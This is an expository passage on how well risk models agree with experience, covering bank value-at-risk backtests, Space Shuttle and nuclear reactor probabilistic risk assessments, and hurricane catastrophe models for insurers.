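Rescaling also can't supply extreme days that are missing from the sample. In a sample of 500 days, the largest gain and loss mark roughly the most extreme 0.2 percent at each end. A real ten-day period has about a 4 percent chance (1 − 0.996^10) of containing a day outside those limits, and such a period is likely to matter for a 99% VaR. Even when Pritsker gave the method the correct volatility model and two years of data, it underestimated the ten-day VaR about two thirds of the time, by about 10 percent on average in those cases.

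VaR models that respond faster to volatility can force traders to find more cash at short notice. Clearing houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers of many contracts, often use these models to set margin, the collateral that traders must deposit against losses. For a $100 million position in US crude oil, Gurrola-Perez and Murphy's historical simulation raised the required margin by at most about $0.4 million in any five days, while one of the filtered versions raised it by up to $2.4 million. Over the whole period, the highest margin was 1.7 times the lowest with historical simulation and 2.8 times with the filtered version.

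Risk managers call this procyclicality, because demands for cash increase when markets are already under stress. Traders who must raise cash quickly may sell, which can push prices down further and raise volatility again. EU rules require clearing houses to limit procyclicality, for example by keeping margin at or above a VaR based on ten years of equally weighted data. Traders then deposit more in calm periods and face smaller increases later.

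Gurrola-Perez and Murphy also built a deliberately cynical model to show how little a good backtest can prove. Its risk estimate starts at the fifth-worst loss in 500 days. After three or more exceedances in two years, it moves to the next larger loss, and after one or none, it moves to the next smaller. The rule doesn't model how prices behave, but on one of their portfolios it had five exceedances while ordinary historical simulation had seven. Regulators who care only about the count might accept it, but its success doesn't show how the portfolio would fare in a new kind of market.

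### How far the models disagree

In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) compared 99% VaRs from six common methods, including historical simulation, two GARCH models and extreme value theory. Each day they divided the highest estimate by the lowest. For the S&P 500, this ratio averaged 1.76 from 1974 to 2012, but reached 9.5 around the 1987 crash and 6.7 in the recession of 2007–2009. For the insurer AIG, which the US government rescued in 2008, it reached 13.9.

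No single method caused the gap. With any one of the six left out, the S&P 500 average stayed between 1.64 and 1.76, and the 1987 peak stayed near 9 or above. Part of the gap arises because GARCH estimates rise within a day of a crash and an average over 1,000 days does not. But the methods agree mainly when the choice between them matters little, and a bank's managers can't tell during a crisis which estimate to trust.

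The banks' own choices have a smaller but more lasting effect. Mariathasan and colleagues linked differences of 10 to 50 percent in reported risk to the simulation method and the length of the data, and these differences applied in ordinary reporting as well as in crises. They also found that banks that scaled up a one-day VaR reported about 13 percent more risk than those that estimated ten-day losses directly. Outside volatile periods, the choices that lowered reported risk did not lead to frequent exceedances and penalties, so backtests gave banks little reason to avoid those choices.

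Danielsson and colleagues suspect two reasons why the models disagree during crises. Crises are rare, so the record contains few to estimate from. The models also treat a crash as an external shock, although traders help create it by reacting to one another and to their own risk limits. A causal model of a market would have to represent those reactions, and none of the six models does.

In one such causal theory, VaR limits worsen crises because many banks' VaRs jump at once and the banks all have to sell. O'Brien and Szerszen's data give this theory limited support, though they cover only five banks in one crisis, which is too few to settle the question. The five banks' VaRs did move closely together in the crisis, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.82. But they mostly rose slowly over many months, and O'Brien and Szerszen doubted that such a slow rise could produce the strong feedback the theory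 requires.

### March 2020 and April 2025

Nine of the largest US banks had 57 exceedances during the Covid-19 crash in the first quarter of 2020, or 6.3 each, when about 0.6 each would have been normal. Abboud and colleagues at the Federal Reserve compared this with simple methods applied to an equal mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. Historical simulation had nine exceedances. GARCH had six, or eleven when its data arrived a week late and its settings dated from 2019.

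They concluded that extraordinary markets were the main cause, not faulty models. US regulators agreed and disregarded the exceedances from 6 to 27 March, after freezing the multipliers to prevent a $3.3 billion increase in capital requirements. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) announced similar relief in the UK. The regulators feared that higher requirements would make banks lend and trade less just when the economy needed them to do more. The largest banks had also made money overall, because profits on new trades during the day more than offset losses on the holdings they started with.

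BloombergQuint's *Investment Banks Get a Coronavirus Trading Pass* objected that the regulators were choosing to ignore a warning. The objection has some force. If the simple methods also failed, the banks may have used the record about as well as anyone could, but their risk estimates were still too low when the losses came. Evidence also suggests that the banks could have done better. According to *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), exceedances in the previous ten business days helped predict further ones, especially during the crisis. So did the level of the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility. An accurate VaR would already have reflected that information.

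US banks together had 207 exceedances in that quarter. They next came under comparable strain in April 2025, when President Trump's tariff announcements unsettled markets. The Risk.net article *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic* counts 34 exceedances in the second quarter, the most since early 2020. The penalties applied this time, and Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that the bank's multiplier rose to 3.5, the level for six exceedances in 250 days. In Europe, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank had two exceedances each in April, according to *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*.

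### The move to expected shortfall

Neither VaR nor a count of exceedances measures how far losses go beyond VaR. Two banks with the same VaR and the same number of exceedances may lose very different amounts on those days. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, has therefore decided to base market-risk capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. For a normal distribution, this is almost the same as a 99% VaR, at 2.34 standard deviations compared with 2.33. For a heavy-tailed distribution, expected shortfall is usually higher than the 99% VaR.

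The United States has been slow to adopt the standard. *Capital Recalibration*, by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, describes how regulators paused a 2023 plan after the industry opposed it, then published new proposals in March 2026. Reuters' *Wall St banks turn on each other as capital fight nears endgame* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve was still completing its overhaul of capital rules in late August.

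Under the Basel standard, banks that use their own models estimate expected shortfall for stressed conditions only, so their capital requirements should rise less when markets become turbulent. Supervisors will still judge the models by counting VaR exceedances. If a single trading desk has too many, they can also stop it from using the model and apply a standard formula instead.

Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than VaR because it depends on the few largest losses. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated it by combining GARCH with extreme value theory. On the crisis days when bank 4's losses exceeded the VaR from the same method, the estimated average loss was 45 percent below the actual average. Danielsson and colleagues tested the committee's 2013 proposal, which combined expected shortfall with overlapping ten-day periods. The average ratio of the highest to the lowest estimate for the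 S&P 500 rose from 1.76 to 2.63. Most of the increase came from the overlapping periods, because each extreme day appears in ten of them.

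## Rockets and reactors: component models against accident counts

A large bank can compare its VaR with about 250 new results a year. But NASA flew the Space Shuttle just 135 times in 30 years, and the world's commercial nuclear reactors have had only a handful of accidents that melted their fuel. Engineers calculate the chance of a serious accident from the failure rates of parts, many of which they can test repeatedly. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), uses a causal model of how a system fails. There have been enough rocket and reactor accidents to compare some of its results with the actual count.

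### Building an accident from its parts

Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the power grid once every ten years on average. Even after shutdown, the fuel produces enough heat to melt itself, so pumps must keep cooling it. Without the grid, these pumps depend on two diesel generators. If both generators fail, one more pump can run on the reactor's steam.

An event tree follows the accident forward in time. It starts with the loss of grid power and splits at each safety system into a branch where the system works and one where it fails. The fuel melts on the branch where both generators and then the steam pump fail.

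A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes. One generator fails if its engine doesn't start (1.2 percent of attempts), its battery is flat (0.5 percent) or its fuel is bad (0.3 percent). Any one of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate and adds their small probabilities to get about 2 percent. The plant loses all its generator power only if both generators fail, so the analyst joins the two with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. If the steam pump fails 5 percent of the time, the yearly chance of a melt by this route is 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.05, or 1 in 500,000.

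A full PRA adds up many such routes. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, instructors and others contributed to the one that Hamlin, Canga and colleagues describe in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. A PRA still depends on records, mostly of pumps, valves and batteries, which fail far more often than whole reactors or spacecraft.

### One cause that disables every backup

Multiplying the two generators' failure probabilities is correct only if they fail independently. Suppose they share a fuel tank, and water in the tank, which stops both, accounts for 0.2 percentage points of each generator's 2 percent chance of failure. The chance that both fail is then 0.002 + 0.018², or about 0.0023. That is almost six times the earlier figure, and it raises the yearly chance of a melt to about 1 in 86,000.

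Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It also makes an extra backup less useful. A third generator would divide the risk by 50 if the generators failed independently, but would reduce it by only about 14 percent if all three drew on the same tank.

The Shuttle's four primary flight computers ran the same software. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, describes a training session in September 1981 when a crew simulated an emergency landing in Spain after all three engines had failed. All four computers froze. The error occurred only if the computers detected the third engine's failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second's. It had been on board during the first flight that April. A separate backup system took over in the simulator, but the three extra primary computers gave no protection because they all contained the same error.

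Analysts can include a common cause in a fault tree once they have thought of it. Two of the ten largest risks in the 2009 Shuttle PRA were common-cause failures, one of the electrical power system in orbit (1 in 5,510 flights) and one of the auxiliary power units during re-entry (1 in 7,350). These probabilities are hard to estimate because simultaneous failures are rare. The estimate for the auxiliary power units had almost doubled since the previous edition, after the analysts re-examined their data.

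### The Shuttle before Challenger

The Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven astronauts. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

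The most relevant record was for solid-fuel rockets, because the Shuttle used two of them as boosters. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Some of these failures occurred on early flights of new designs, so Feynman considered 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought careful inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Even at 1 in 1,000 per booster, the two boosters alone would have failed on about 1 flight in 500, which is 200 times the failure rate managers estimated for the whole Shuttle.

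NASA officials objected that these were unmanned rockets. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

The management figure was not based on a validated model. According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, NASA needed a risk study because the Shuttle was to launch Galileo, a space probe that carried plutonium. The first study found that boosters of this kind had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA then "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000, and the Air Force complained that this had no quantitative justification. A separate analysis at NASA's Johnson Space Center assigned a probability of 1 in 100,000 to the kind of booster failure that later destroyed Challenger. The official estimate may also have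 depended on who was asked, since NASA's director of Shuttle operations later gave it as 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The record therefore contradicted an assumption, although the Shuttle case is sometimes described as a victory of the record over a model.

Jones, who works at NASA, traces the problem to the Apollo programme. A PRA had given Apollo less than a 5 percent chance of success, and NASA's administrator stopped the work for fear that such numbers would do "irreparable harm". Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon and lost nobody in space. Either the estimate was far too pessimistic or the engineers made the spacecraft much safer after seeing it. Managers concluded that risk calculations were of little use. Jones argues that abandoning them led to a Shuttle with no escape system and a crew cabin beside the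 rockets. He may be right, but by his own account NASA set aside unwelcome estimates twice, so another PRA might not have changed the design.

Feynman made his own estimate for the Shuttle's main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the known problems that nobody had fixed. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000 and NASA's own engineers 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, and management again claimed 1 in 100,000.

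Feynman also objected to the way officials used successful flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, once to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut to the full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. They supported this with a curve fitted to earlier data, although some points were twice or half the fitted value. The designers had not meant the rings to erode, and Feynman considered any erosion a warning. A count of 24 flights and no losses leaves out the erosion, which was the most useful evidence the flights had produced.

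### NASA's estimate in hindsight

Near the end of the programme, NASA re-estimated the risk of earlier Shuttle flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) adapted the latest Shuttle PRA, which included everything NASA had learned in 30 years, to the vehicle as it was at key earlier flights, and put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. Press accounts relayed in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. By the last flights, the estimate was 1 in 90.

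NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 67. The table shows how well three estimates fit the flights up to Challenger.

| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss | Chance that the first loss comes on flight 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 for nine flights, then 1 in 10 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 67 | 70% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.001% |

If the hindsight estimate is right, NASA was lucky to reach the 25th flight. The 7 percent rises only to about 9 percent if the risk is taken as 1 in 12 for the first four flights, when the crews had ejection seats, and 1 in 10 for the rest. The 24 successes alone therefore favour a lower risk. But once the loss on flight 25 is included, a risk of 1 in 67 fits the record only about one and a half times as well as the hindsight figures, so these flights barely distinguish between them. They do rule out the management figure,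 which made a loss on that flight about 700 times less likely than NASA's later estimate did.

Losses over the whole programme also suggest that the hindsight figures may be somewhat too high, though two accidents are too few to show it. The press figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, when there was one. Even if each of the other 110 flights had carried only the final risk of 1 in 90, the expected total would be 3.8, and the chance of two losses or fewer would be about one in four. Most of those flights were riskier, so the true chance is lower.

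The hindsight PRA is not an independent check either, because its builders knew about both accidents. The same problem affects a comparison Hamlin and colleagues made in 2009. Their PRA gave a risk of 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59, which they considered consistent with two losses in 129 flights. But the 1 in 85 applied to the Shuttle after the repairs that followed both accidents, while most of the 129 flights were of earlier, more dangerous versions. All 22 flights after the loss of Columbia in 2003 returned safely, but there would have been almost a 50 percent chance of that even if the risk had been 1 in 30 per flight.

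NASA could have known that the Shuttle's risk might be high, although the programme manager said in 2011 that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss were compatible with a risk of up to 1 in 8 per flight. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that an early analysis by Weatherwax had put the risk at 1 in 35.

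Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps and hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent. To comply with a regulation, NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the external fuel tank. More foam broke off and hit the Shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80 percent. A piece of foam later destroyed Columbia. A reliability curve that improves with every flight would have missed this increase, because it cannot represent a change in the foam.

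### Correcting for causes nobody has listed

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a careful PRA would have shown before each accident. They took the hindsight model and gave booster failures and foam strikes the low probabilities that analysts might have assigned them if neither accident had happened. Before Challenger's last flight, the hindsight risk was about five times this estimate, so a careful PRA in 1986 would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50. This is too low, but it is far closer to the hindsight risk than 1 in 100,000 and would have been alarming.

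Later PRAs were too optimistic as well. One gave 1 in 131, and another gave 1 in 234 in 1998, five years before the loss of Columbia. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, blame much of this optimism on the focus on hardware. They reviewed 54 failures and other serious incidents, mostly of rockets and spacecraft, and found that human mistakes were the main root causes. In 1999, for instance, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit after a chain of errors that failure rates for valves or engines do not include. Someone had entered an exponent in the flight software as zero instead of one, the engineers had tested the software with default values, and launch staff who noticed something odd did not follow it up.

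Williams and colleagues had experts score a rocket programme on a dozen kinds of human root cause and converted the scores into a probability of failure. For the Titan IV with its Centaur upper stage, the method gave 4.5 percent and the actual failure rate was 6.7 percent, which they call reasonable agreement. However, the scores for individual causes were far off, so the total may have been close partly because errors cancelled out.

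Other engineers correct the PRA with the launch record. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) explains that new rockets fail much more often than PRAs predict because a PRA usually describes a mature vehicle whose design errors engineers have already found. Cross and Vesely counted the first and second launches of new or heavily modified US rockets since 1980, leaving out developers with fewer than five earlier successes. Fifteen of the 151 launches failed, or about 1 in 10, with a 90 percent interval from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7.

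They then divided the failures among the parts responsible. Upper-stage engines, for example, had failed three times in 148 uses, or 2 percent. For an imaginary rocket with two of these engines, three first-stage engines and two solid boosters, the parts added up to a 13.4 percent chance of failure on the first flight. If the boosters and upper-stage engines came from rockets that had already flown successfully, the chance fell to 9 percent. To combine this with a PRA, they use

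p = (1 − f) × PRA estimate + f × early-flight estimate,

where f is 1 for an untried part and 0 for a mature one. An upper-stage engine with a good history gets an f of 0.12. If a PRA put the risk from the two engines at 0.2 percent and the early-flight record put it at 4 percent, the combined estimate would be about 0.66 percent, more than three times the PRA's.

Benjamin and colleagues propose a simpler correction, which is to add a margin for unknown and underappreciated causes. They compared early and late failure rates for several rockets. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, the initial risk from all causes was about ten times the known risk. For the US Atlas, it was about three times. For Delta, which reused an older rocket's design and replaced its unreliable parts, the two risks were almost the same. For a new system with new technology,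 a tight schedule and a hierarchical management, they suggest adding four times the calculated risk, so that 1 in 200 becomes 1 in 40. After 125 flights with a settled failure rate, they would add nothing.

Both corrections improve on a PRA that assumes its list of causes is complete. But someone still has to judge how mature a part is or how much a schedule matters, and the margins come from only a few programmes. Cross and Vesely warn that a rocket with new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has. In that case the launch record will help only if new designs keep failing in unforeseen ways at about the old rate.

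### Core melts per reactor-year

Nuclear engineers started with even less data. In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts about an accident in which a reactor lost its coolant and its emergency cooling and containment also failed. The experts put the chance at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

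The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). It estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes in its history that limited data made the calculations uncertain, but that the team presented the low probabilities with a confidence that hid this uncertainty. After strong criticism, the NRC set up an outside review in 1977, which concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error.

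Some nuclear engineers disagreed. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) compared the estimate with the operating experience of US reactors, of similar reactors worldwide, and of these plus the US Navy's. It concluded that the estimate could not be too low. That conclusion was much too strong, because the world's commercial reactors had then run for fewer than 4,000 reactor-years, and even 4,000 reactor-years without a melt would be compatible with a rate of one melt per 1,300 reactor-years.

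Benjamin and colleagues later counted three core-melt accidents at commercial reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Other ways of counting give quite different rates.

| What is counted | Count | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Melted reactors, with Fukushima's three counted separately | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
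| Accidents in the early years only | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Accidents from causes that risk studies already covered | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

One tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, so they are not independent evidence, though counting each reactor makes sense for someone who wants to know how many will melt. The early period gives a high rate partly because it ends soon after an accident. The last row rests on the argument that the 1975 study left out the poor control-room instruments that misled operators at Three Mile Island, and that the operators' actions at Chernobyl were beyond the scope of risk analysis at the time. The study did well if only Fukushima counts, but people who live near a reactor are exposed to every cause of a melt, including those that analysts left out, so 1 in 5,000 is the more relevant comparison for them. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that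 the total risk in 1975 was four to ten times the study's estimate.

Analysts can also disagree about which reactors belong in the reference class. The 1975 study covered US reactors, and Chernobyl had a Soviet design that no US power company used. Excluding Chernobyl would also mean excluding the operating years of similar reactors. Including early prototypes would add partial meltdowns to the count, such as the one at Fermi 1, near Detroit, in 1966.

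With so few accidents, chance also matters. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4 percent. The count is therefore fairly strong evidence that the study's figure was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but much weaker evidence of how far too low, since a 95 percent interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 24,000.

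PRAs of individual plants have since produced lower numbers, which are even harder to check. In a later study of five US plants, the NRC advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year because of the remaining uncertainties in PRA. Lowering the rule of three's limit to that level would take 300,000 reactor-years without a melt, 20 times the experience in Benjamin and colleagues' count. The NRC study also lists kinds of failure that engineers had recognised poorly or not at all in 1975, including leaking seals on coolant pumps and hidden dependencies between systems. Engineers had since found new ways to rescue a plant during an accident too, so not all the omissions made the 1975 estimates too low.

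The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, considers plant risk studies too optimistic overall. It objects that the NRC required owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations, and that the studies ignored the used fuel stored in pools outside the reactor. The missing standards could affect the core-damage figures themselves. Because those figures exclude accidents in the fuel pools, they cover only part of the danger from a plant.

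### Which part to fix

Two losses in 129 flights can tell NASA that the Shuttle was dangerous, but not what to repair next. The 2009 PRA ranked the causes:

| Cause of loss | Chance per flight | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Micrometeoroids and orbital debris | 1 in 277 | 31% |
| Main engine failure | 1 in 652 | 13% |
| Debris during ascent, such as foam | 1 in 840 | 10% |
| Crew error during re-entry | 1 in 1,220 | 7% |
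| Solid booster motor failure | 1 in 1,530 | 6% |

Engineers can also change the model to see what a fix would achieve. In the previous edition, debris during ascent was the largest risk, at 1 in 250. Hamlin and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement to less foam coming loose and half to inspecting the Shuttle in orbit, repairing it there or rescuing the crew. Accident counts could not have separated these two effects. In the two-generator reactor example, the fault tree shows that the shared tank causes about 86 percent of double failures, so the owner should install a second tank before buying a third generator.

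Such a ranking may be useful even if the total is wrong, as long as it includes the largest causes. Rankings for the early Shuttle omitted these causes or placed them much too low. If Benjamin and colleagues' factor of five is right, about 80 percent of the risk on Challenger's last flight came from causes that a PRA of the time would have missed or underestimated, and NASA could have spent its money on the wrong parts. Some fixes also protect against causes other than the one that prompted them. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began photographing each Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids.

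## Hurricane and wildfire insurance: from loss history to simulation

Insurers now estimate hurricane losses much as engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident, by calculating each step that leads to the loss. They use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible disasters and the insured losses each would cause. Hurricanes reach the US coast in most years, so modellers can compare some of these steps with real events far more often than reactor engineers can, though the storms that could bankrupt an insurer are very rare.

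### From a storm to an insured loss

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018) divides a catastrophe model into four stages. The model starts with a catalogue of simulated storms, each with a path, a strength and a yearly probability. Modellers create these storms by varying and recombining features of historical ones, such as pressure, size, speed and direction. The model then calculates each storm's local intensity, such as the peak wind speed at every insured house. Next, it uses the wind speed and features of the building, such as its age and construction, to estimate damage as a share of the building's value. Finally, it applies the terms of the insurance contract. If a house worth $200,000 suffers 10 percent damage and the policy has a 2 percent deductible, the owner pays the first $4,000 and the insurer pays the remaining $16,000.

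Suppose an insurer's catalogue contained only five storms.

| Storm | Chance per year | Insured loss | Chance of a loss at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | $900 million | 0.2% | 500 years |
| B | 0.3% | $600 million | 0.5% | 200 years |
| C | 0.5% | $400 million | 1% | 100 years |
| D | 1% | $200 million | 2% | 50 years |
| E | 3% | $50 million | 5% | 20 years |

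The modeller fills in the fourth column by adding each storm's probability to those of all the costlier storms. (The sums are very slightly too high, because two storms could strike in the same year.) The insurer's 1-in-100-year loss is therefore $400 million. Insurers call such a figure a probable maximum loss, although larger losses can happen. The average annual loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability, which is $9.1 million.

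Premiums have to cover more than the average annual loss. In the Academy's example of a house in Monroe County, which includes the Florida Keys, that loss makes up about a quarter of the hurricane premium. About half is a charge for how much losses vary from year to year, and the rest covers expenses. The insurer can also use the model to estimate the effect of installing storm shutters, which in Monroe County would reduce the average annual loss by 14 percent. The insurer could not learn this from past claims if none of the houses had shutters.

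Modellers can check the intensity and damage stages after every storm by comparing the calculated winds with measurements and the calculated damage with claims, and the contract stage is mostly arithmetic. Moody's RMS, one of the main modelling firms, reports validating its hurricane model with thousands of wind and storm-surge observations and more than $300 billion of industry losses. These comparisons are independent tests only where the firm did not also use the data to tune the model.

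The probabilities in the storm catalogue are much harder to check, because they come largely from the historical record. The Academy notes that 150 years of Texas history include no Category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind. Modellers still include such storms in the catalogue, but they have to estimate their frequency from weaker storms, other coasts and atmospheric science. Simulating 10,000 storms adds no evidence about that frequency beyond the record and the science used to build the catalogue.

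### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on 24 August 1992 and cost insurers $15.5 billion. Karen Clark had founded the first catastrophe-modelling firm, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), five years earlier. She told Business Insurance in 2017 that people in the industry had thought the worst case was about $7 billion, while the first hurricane model gave losses of up to $60 billion. Clark recalls that people told her she was crazy when AIR estimated, within hours of landfall, that Andrew would cost $13 billion.

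Clark sold catastrophe models, so her account needs support from people who did not. The Insurance Research Council's *Catastrophic Losses* (1986), an industry study, examined how insurers would cope with two $7 billion hurricanes. This shows that the industry used the figure for a severe storm, but it doesn't show that many insurers considered it the maximum. The Academy also reports the $13 billion estimate. *Catastrophe Risk* (2005), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says that 11 insurers failed after Andrew. Keykhah, in *Global Hazards Catastrophic Risk*, also describes a large gap between the losses the industry thought probable and those it suffered. The previous major windstorm in the region, Betsy in 1965, had cost about $3 billion in 1992 dollars.

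Insurers underestimated hurricane risk partly because their loss records covered a quiet period. John Kollar of the Insurance Services Office, an industry data organisation, said in Business Insurance's *Computer models offer insurers more data on risk* (1997) that rate-makers had relied on 30 years of losses, and that few destructive hurricanes had struck in the 1960s and 1970s. A 30-year record has a 55 percent chance of missing a hurricane that strikes once every 50 years on average.

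The coast had also filled with buildings. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016), insurers used premiums to estimate their possible losses and were not monitoring how much property they covered. Hurricane Hugo, which struck South Carolina in 1989, cost only $4 billion and made insurers more complacent. Yet Hugo and Andrew had nearly the same maximum winds, as Clark pointed out in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992), and the Miami area had almost four times as many people as the Charleston area.

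Multiplying Hugo's cost by four gives $16 billion, very close to what Andrew actually cost. The match is partly luck, because the two storms differed in size and Andrew missed downtown Miami. Still, insurers could have learned from the record that a loss far above $7 billion was possible. Their mistake was to use only a short part of the record and not adjust it for the growth in coastal property.

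AIR's estimate was about 16 percent too low, which was impressive so soon after the storm. But AIR already knew where Andrew had struck and roughly how strong it was. The estimate therefore tested the model's intensity and damage stages and its property data, but not its assumptions about how often such storms occur. Insurers also need to know that frequency to set premiums and hold enough capital.

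Insurers widely adopted catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew, but users had mixed views of them. Jayant Khadilkar, who worked on modelling at a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), told Business Insurance in 1997 that "no one knows if the numbers are right or wrong" in absolute terms, but he found the models excellent for telling a good set of policies from a bad one. An actuary at another reinsurer said most insurers cared little about how the models worked and only wanted a figure to show the rating agencies, which judge whether an insurer can pay its claims.

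The industry coped better in 2004, when hurricanes cost insurers more than $20 billion in Florida and only one insurer there failed. The GAO suggests that stronger building codes and stricter choices about which properties to insure may have helped. Models influenced some of those choices, but we can't tell from the number of failures how much the models helped.

### Past losses adjusted for growth

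A long loss record becomes much more useful if analysts allow for growth in the property exposed to storms. Pielke, Landsea and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record*, estimate what a past hurricane would cost today as

loss at the time × inflation × growth in wealth per person × growth in the population of the affected coastal counties.

The New England hurricane of 1938 caused $306 million of damage. By 1995, prices had risen by a factor of 11.75, wealth per person by 2.224 and the coastal population by 2.08, so the same storm would have cost about $16.6 billion. The adjustment also removes the apparent surge in hurricane losses, since adjusted losses were considerably higher in 1926–1935 than in 1986–1995. After adjustment, the costliest storm in the data was the one that hit Miami in 1926. In 1998 it would have caused more than $80 billion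 of insured and uninsured damage, almost three times as much as Hurricane Andrew.

Pielke and colleagues proposed using these adjusted losses as a baseline that catastrophe models should have to beat. They compared this with a test of tornado forecasts from the 1880s, in which the forecaster was right 96.6 percent of the time, but predicting "no tornado" every day would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

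They also made a preliminary comparison using AIR's estimates of the insured losses that past hurricanes would have caused in 1998. For storms from 1952 to 1995, these came to 56 percent of the total adjusted losses. Insurance had covered about 50 percent of the total in recent storms, so the model's figures were about 12 percent higher than that share would imply. The ratio stayed roughly stable over several decades. This is good evidence that the model's losses were reasonable overall for the kinds of storm that had already happened, but it doesn't test the probabilities AIR gave to storms that hadn't. The comparison also relied on data from AIR, and one of the paper's four authors worked for an insurer.

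The adjustment relies on a simple causal assumption, that losses grow in proportion to wealth and population. The result would be too high if houses had become stronger, and too low if more holiday homes had been built on the coast, because their owners do not count as residents. Pielke and colleagues suggested refining the method with data on housing and construction, and did not intend it to replace the models.

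### The five-year hurricane forecasts

Hurricanes cost US insurers more than $80 billion in 2004 and 2005. In 2006 the three main modelling firms, AIR, EQECAT and Risk Management Solutions (RMS, now Moody's RMS), offered new versions of their models. Earlier versions had used average hurricane frequencies from more than a century of records. The new versions used the frequencies the firms expected over the next five years, because they believed the Atlantic had entered a more active period.

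Clark, who had by then left AIR, described the changes in the actuaries' newsletter Risk Management (2009). AIR raised its estimate of average annual losses by 40 percent, using a forecast of sea temperatures and a statistical relation between sea temperatures and hurricanes. RMS also raised its estimate by 40 percent, and EQECAT by 35 to 37 percent. For the insurer with five storms in its catalogue, making each storm 40 percent more frequent would raise the average annual loss from $9.1 million to $12.7 million and make the $400 million loss a 1-in-71-year event.

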